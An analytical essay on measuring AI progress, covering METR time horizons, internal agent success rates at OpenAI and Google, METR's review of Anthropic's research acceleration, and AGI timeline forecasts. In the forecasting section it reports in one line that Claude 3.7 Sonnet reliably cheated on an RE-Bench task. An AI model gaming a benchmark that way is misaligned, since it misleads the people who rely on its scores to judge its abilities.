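The weak results could mean that current methods work well only for checkable tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, takes this view of the gains on METR's chart. He thinks much of the recent improvement comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, which probably help most in areas like programming. The chart doesn't show, for example, that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the main plot points sensibly. Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is too low for most work.

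Alternatively, models' judgement and vision may simply lag behind their other abilities. Many tests that once exposed an obvious weakness stopped doing so, as SuperGLUE did within two years. SimpleBench, a set of questions that are easy to get wrong through careless reasoning, is a more recent case. According to Epoch AI, models had come close to the average human score by May 2026, after a year and a half of improvement. Some models still made basic mistakes, such as advising people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned.

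The benchmarks on which models have already caught up with humans are a biased sample. Researchers could see models catch up on SuperGLUE because it had an answer key, but developers can also train models for a test that has one. If judgement tasks are different because they lack an answer key, past progress on solved benchmarks is weak evidence of how models will do on them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence, because people graded the work and scores still rose quickly.

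The evidence fits the view that models are better at completing specified work than at deciding what is worth doing. Models have improved quickly at producing a report or an animation to someone else's brief, even when only people can judge the result. The poor results in METR's evaluation-design task, Kirgis and colleagues' study and Anthropic's trial all came from work that required the model to choose an approach and recognise whether it was any good. The speedrun also fits this view, since agents had many usable ideas but few original ones.

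This distinction is tentative because the research studies are much smaller than the tests of paid work and set a higher standard. Specialists were looking for something new and useful, while the clients on the Remote Labor Index only needed a result as good as the freelancer's. A model as good as an average researcher might still fail all three research tests.

A lag seems the better explanation for vision and for much of robotics. Their results are often easy to check, simulators and image generators can supply almost unlimited practice, and the available trends are upward. A training signal for research judgement is harder to identify. Companies could reward agents for research ideas that turn out well, but a small experiment may take hours and a new research direction may take years. This delay won't matter much if models can learn judgement from quick experiments and apply it to slower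 questions. Otherwise, progress in research judgement could remain slow even while models improve at the rest of research work.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Changes in graders' standards add to the difficulty. Researchers who have read many competent AI proposals may expect more from the next one, so a better model could get the same rating as its predecessor. METR could reduce this problem by mixing old and new models' proposals and having the same people grade them without knowing which model wrote which.

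## Records of AI at work inside companies

AI companies also have records of the work their staff hand to agents. These jobs involve vague requests, unfinished code and broken tools, which most benchmarks leave out. But nobody set them up as a test, so a company has to work out afterwards how long each job would have taken a person and whether the agent did it properly.

### How OpenAI counts success

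OpenAI published detailed figures of this kind in September 2026 and updated them in November. For the September post, it used an AI classifier to assess whether agents had done what its researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 40, leaving out the other 20 gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

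A success in September could include human help. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the post, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

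With differences this large, the average success rate depends on what people ask for. If half the requests were for monitoring and half for code to run models, the average would be 52%. If researchers noticed what agents are good at and made 70% of their requests about monitoring, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate can also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers give better agents harder jobs.

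In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks of four to eight hours. A system with that failure rate could still meet OpenAI's definition, which doesn't include a success rate.

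### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He compares these figures with the time horizons that METR's benchmark would probably give, estimated from scores on the capability index. Those horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

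Those hours are extrapolations, but METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The two figures come from different companies' models, but the gap is too large to be just a product of the extrapolation.

Agents can still be useful on tasks where they often fail. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first saves about an hour on average, if the researcher catches the failures. This may partly explain why the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers.

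Agents at Google can contribute to large jobs even with a nine-minute horizon. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, they are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines from the programming languages C and C++ into Rust. As with the programs in MirrorCode, the old version shows what the new one should do.

### Why the same agent does worse at work

Part of the gap may arise because the estimates are based on different people. METR's horizons use the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam reports that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, who know the code well, a task that takes them 16 minutes might take METR's programmers as long as 160. Naam replies that his gaps are much larger than ten-fold, but dividing them by ten would leave gaps of only 3.3-fold and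 4.1-fold, or seven or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. OpenAI's September post mentions only the time "a human" would take, so it isn't clear how much of this correction applies.

The agent also has less context at work. Benchmark instructions usually contain what it needs to know, but a researcher may write one line that makes sense only to someone who remembers last week's experiment. A newly hired expert would probably fail at that request too, so the failure is poor evidence that the agent lacks technical skill. But it is evidence of the weakness Yao described, because a colleague would soon learn the background, while an agent may have to start again each time.

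Some requests are so ambiguous that nobody could complete them as written. These requests greatly reduce the 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. If 15% of all requests fail whatever the agent does, it has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of about 24 minutes, which becomes its new 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon falls by a smaller proportion, from ten hours to 6.6.

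Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, but he doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Google's. Google's nine minutes may therefore be a bigger underestimate than OpenAI's 16 minutes.

The benchmark scores may also overstate what the model can do. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees doubted whether Argon's scores matched its abilities, particularly in programming. They found it uneven at building websites and apps. Other employees thought Google had caught up with its rivals.

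So agents seem to be less reliable at work than on METR's tasks. But the factors of 33 and 41 also include differences in how people estimate time and write requests, so they don't measure missing ability alone.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The widening matters more than the gap's size, because a constant gap would only delay the effects of progress, while a growing one would suggest that benchmark gains are carrying over to work less and less.

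OpenAI's success rates for the two longer groups of tasks allow a rough check. We can fit METR's curve to them by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middles of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. The result depends on whether March and October each get their own curve or share the same steepness:

| Estimate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon, separate curves | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
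| 80% horizon, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon, same steepness | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 80% horizon, same steepness | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |

With separate curves, the 80% horizon hardly changes, roughly as Naam found, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not far from the four months on benchmarks. With curves of the same steepness, both horizons double every three and a half months. Using the same steepness also predicted METR's own results better.

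I wouldn't put much weight on any single number in the table. Each month's curve is fitted exactly to two success rates, which leaves no data to check the fit, and the 80% values are far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. OpenAI's charts cover other task lengths, so Naam's 80% figure may be better founded than these. OpenAI also updated its method in November, so we can't simply continue the September series.

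Still, agents' success on tasks of two to eight hours rose about as fast as we would expect from the benchmark trend, unless most of the rise came from a change in what researchers asked for. The slow growth that Naam describes is on short tasks. A vague request or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a long one, and a more capable agent may not help much. The evidence that agents' performance at work lags behind their benchmark results is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing.

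### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on task lengths, but it let METR examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version of the roughly 100-page report. The blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

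METR reported on 5 November that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

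The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, which didn't include the newest models, was 1.7, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores fit a smaller speed-up of about 1.4 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in scores. Suppose an index that used to gain ten points a year now gains 19. If five of those points came from the larger run, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

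METR repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and without some of the models, and almost always got a speed-up of around two. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but it doesn't tell us whether the jump will happen again. METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but the other reasons are mostly in the parts that Anthropic removed.

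Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of making two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

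Other companies report less acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points Epoch gives for the best models overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it says AI is automating parts of the work. Anthropic may have sped up more because it is ahead in using AI for research, or because it was catching up with the others on the tests. METR says catching up could explain why Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller beside other companies' models.

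The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so even a speed-up of exactly 1.9 wouldn't show that models' judgement is improving any faster. The index can also miss progress. METR notes that mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI systems have started to solve famous open problems.

### AI or money

METR estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Without that use of AI, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate, if the effects of the different causes add together.

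METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that these can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits with Claude being a cause, since it became able to program for hours at a time around October 2025. But many things change in a year at a fast-growing company, so timing alone is weak evidence.

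Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

The two explanations also overlap, because running agents costs money. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the median OpenAI researcher would use $600,000 worth of agents a year at list prices. An economist might rightly count this as spending, and METR might rightly count the result as AI's contribution. To separate the two, we would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought without the agents.

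In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

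More careful estimates are much lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that well-informed employees put the speed-up of their labour closer to 1.5 than to 4. In a survey at OpenAI, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents multiply output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The same reasoning gives about 1.4 for computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so these figures are only a guide to how staff see the tools.

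### Experiments with software developers

People's impressions of their own speed may be unreliable. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster.

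The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Their misjudgment of how AI affected their speed may have outlasted the slowdown.

In February 2026, METR reported follow-up data. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, and the interval again included zero. Many participants had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the true gain may have been larger. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, which makes this kind of experiment less reliable.

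Counting what developers produce doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it measures only quantity. A developer who splits one change into two doubles her count without doing any more work. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The number of finished versions released is a better measure because someone has decided that each one is ready for users, though releases also vary in size.

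### Why output grows less than ability

A team could write three times as much code and release only about a third more software, because writing code is only part of making it. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what users complain about. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

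| Speed-up of the part that AI helps with | That part is 50% of the work | That part is 80% of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 12 times | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| no time at all | 2 | 5 |

If coding is 40% of the work behind a release and becomes three times as fast, the formula gives about 36% more releases. Similarly, a 12-fold speed-up on just over half of Anthropic's research would double its overall pace, so the staff polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right.

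The formula assumes the steps happen one after another, but research teams do many things at once. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* compares the work to a series of bottlenecks of different widths. If the narrowest becomes four times as wide, the next narrowest limits the pace. Most employees could then feel much faster while the company hardly speeds up.

Computing power may be the next bottleneck at AI companies. An agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but running them still requires processors. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other limits ease. It found that its researchers were running more experiments per person in August than at any time since January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

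Deciding which experiments to run is another likely bottleneck. In the September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra said people had come up with all the main ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

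A bottleneck can limit the overall speed-up for a long time, and the speed-up can then rise quickly once the bottleneck eases. In the table, once agents are 12 times faster at half the work, making them infinitely fast at that half would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2. Making them 12 times faster at 95% of the work would raise it to 7.7. A company whose agents are already excellent programmers may therefore gain little from better programming, but a lot if the agents learn to choose good experiments.

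## Forecasts and expert surveys

A saturated benchmark can't show when agents will learn to choose good experiments. Some forecasters therefore list what the benchmark leaves out and estimate how long each missing part will take. Others extrapolate trends in a measure that has no fixed maximum, such as the time horizon. In surveys, experts estimate dates and scores directly.

### Adding up what a benchmark leaves out

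*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A separate supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the programming in AI research. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which experiments to run.

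Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making a training program faster. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

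They then listed seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, and each estimate covers only the work left after the previous milestone. These are the median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own numbers.

| Gap | What the system must now handle | Lifland | FutureSearch |
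| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | projects that take a person a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | files with over 500,000 lines of code in total | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | several programs that must work together | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialisation | the real projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
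| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Other | anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Suppose RE-Bench is saturated in July 2026. Adding Lifland's 42.5 months gives January 2030. But he expected AI to speed up research along the way. The forecast attributes half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, then:

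overall pace = (1 + m) / 2

At saturation m is about 1.2, so progress is 1.1 times as fast as in 2024. When the superhuman coder arrives, m is 8.5 by Lifland's median estimate, and progress is 4.75 times as fast. If m − 1 grows exponentially in between, the 42.5 months fall to about 26, and the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028. Lifland's full simulation, which drew each gap from a wide range instead of using the median, gave December 2028.

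So under this method, the gains after parity are expected to shift from the test to the conditions it leaves out. But most of the estimates are guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic had trends for time horizons and cost, but much less evidence for the rest. For the feedback gap, Lifland used the AI model o3-mini to multiply three rough ranges, and kept the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

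FutureSearch thought this gap would take three times as long. In RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, so the agents may have depended on feedback that real research doesn't provide. Later evidence supports that concern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, compared with a prior expectation of four times.

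FutureSearch (2025) later said it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The published medians for this method were 2032 for FutureSearch, 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after criticism from a reader, Peter Johnson, and Lifland's median moved to March 2030. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. In December 2025, the forecasters reported a bug in their code. In their example, m should be 1.87 halfway through its rise from 1.1 to 8.5, but the code made it 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early.

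### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, which asks when the time horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It needs a current horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time:

number of doublings = log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The best 80% horizon in March 2025 was 15 minutes. Jurkovic required a horizon of 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours, which is ten doublings away. Lifland required ten years, or 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings away. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set a much longer requirement for METR's tasks because they are easier than real ones of the same length. Like the list of gaps, this increase accounts for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, but it does so with a single number.

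The date depends heavily on both choices:

| Doubling time | Required: 1.5 months of work | Required: 10 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates don't include the forecasters' adjustments for cost, unreleased models and AI speeding up research. The last row is the most contentious. The argument for it is that later doublings should be easier, because someone who can manage a one-month project can nearly manage a two-month one. Lifland originally gave this kind of growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%.

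If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 45 months. The horizon then passes every finite length by December 2028, so the required length has little effect on the date. Raising it from 1.5 months to ten years delays the date by only eight months in the third row, compared with 28 months in the second. In the May revision, Lifland made this faster-than-exponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones.

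A modest change in the doubling time can move a forecast by a year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that AI would take about four years to reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks if the doubling time were 170 days, and less than three years if it were four months.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, lowered both inputs, the required horizon from three years to one and the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The shorter horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months, and the shorter doubling time takes 1 to 1.5 months off each remaining doubling.

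By August, the group had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and the level needed at 20 times. If the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

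The endpoint is clearer than a required horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that falls between the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey in April and the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's experiment with programmers.

### How the dates moved

The forecasts first moved later and then much earlier:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
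| December 2025 | automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. That work includes choosing the experiments, so the November forecast is a stronger claim than its date suggests.

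*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the May 2031 date comes from the model that replaced the original one. Much of the press presented it as a delay of about four years from 2027, which had been the scenario authors' most likely single year, though their medians were already later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have a median of 2030 if much of the remaining probability is spread over the following decades.

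Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

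Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate of 1.7. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the growth since then looked less steep. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

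Several of these methods depend on METR's estimate, which is uncertain and hard to check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report is "missing too much". Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

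Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. That is a large change after one report, but his earlier forecasts were very uncertain. In August, his 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Forecasts of a slowdown are often based on computing power. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power.

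Suppose reinforcement learning uses 3% of a company's computing power, and that its use grows tenfold a year while the company's total grows threefold. Its share would be 10% after one year and 33% after two. In the third year it would need more than the company has, so from then on it could not grow faster than the total. If the recent gains came mainly from this growth, they would slow too.

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute, Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Even Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029. The main disagreement is whether AI will have automated enough research by then to make up for the slowdown. The sharp rise in Epoch's index in November 2026 is evidence that a slowdown hasn't already begun, but it doesn't rule one out in 2027.

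Gary Marcus objects to the fast forecasts for other reasons. He called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites a report in The Guardian. His objection to the 50% success rate also affects the forecast dates. Requiring 80% makes METR's horizons about five times shorter, which delays the dates by 2.3 doublings, or nine months if horizons double every four months. In the earlier example of an agent with a ten-hour horizon, requiring 99% made the horizon 200 times shorter, which would delay the dates by about two and a half years at the same doubling rate.

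If the same trend holds at every success rate, requiring higher reliability only makes the forecast dates later. Marcus's objection is stronger if some failures don't become rarer as models improve. Failures caused by ambiguous requests at work or by weak judgement may be examples. Progress would then continue on tasks whose results can be checked and level off elsewhere.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the report, told The Guardian that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have far more practical skill in messy real situations. He also expects enormous inertia in the real world to delay AI's full effects on society.

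### What the expert panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

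The definition of AGI required an AI system to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI lagged could delay the date by years. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

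Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to beat people on every existing benchmark within a few years. But the panel also underestimated the benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared its forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
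| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI has already exceeded the forecasts for the two benchmarks and the time horizon. The FrontierMath score was above Todd's forecast even before Epoch corrected the benchmark, so the corrections can't explain that miss. Superforecasters' predictions were too low by the largest margin. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

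Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. Near the bottom of the S-shaped curve that links ability to score, going from 10% to 20% takes only slightly more improvement than going from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low in the middle of the curve and too high near the top.

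The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters because, in October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. The misses also aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good year for reasoning models would raise all the scores. But AI passed the two benchmark forecasts a full year early, and the timing of the comparison can't explain errors that large.

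Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians may take years to confirm these results, but even then the median forecast would be decades too late.

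People closer to the companies were surprised too. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75% in July. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The graders themselves estimated that the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of them pointed out in a reply that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

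By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in the same scenario. Either the speed-up grew extraordinarily fast in nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. This matters because the shortest forecasts now depend on its size. Benchmark scores may soon be less useful for checking it, since one METR researcher expects that existing tests could stop setting any upper limit on AI ability by mid-2027.

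The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that its 2050 date is too late. Revenue and the use of AI at work were also higher than expected, though use exceeded expectations by much less than benchmark scores did. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
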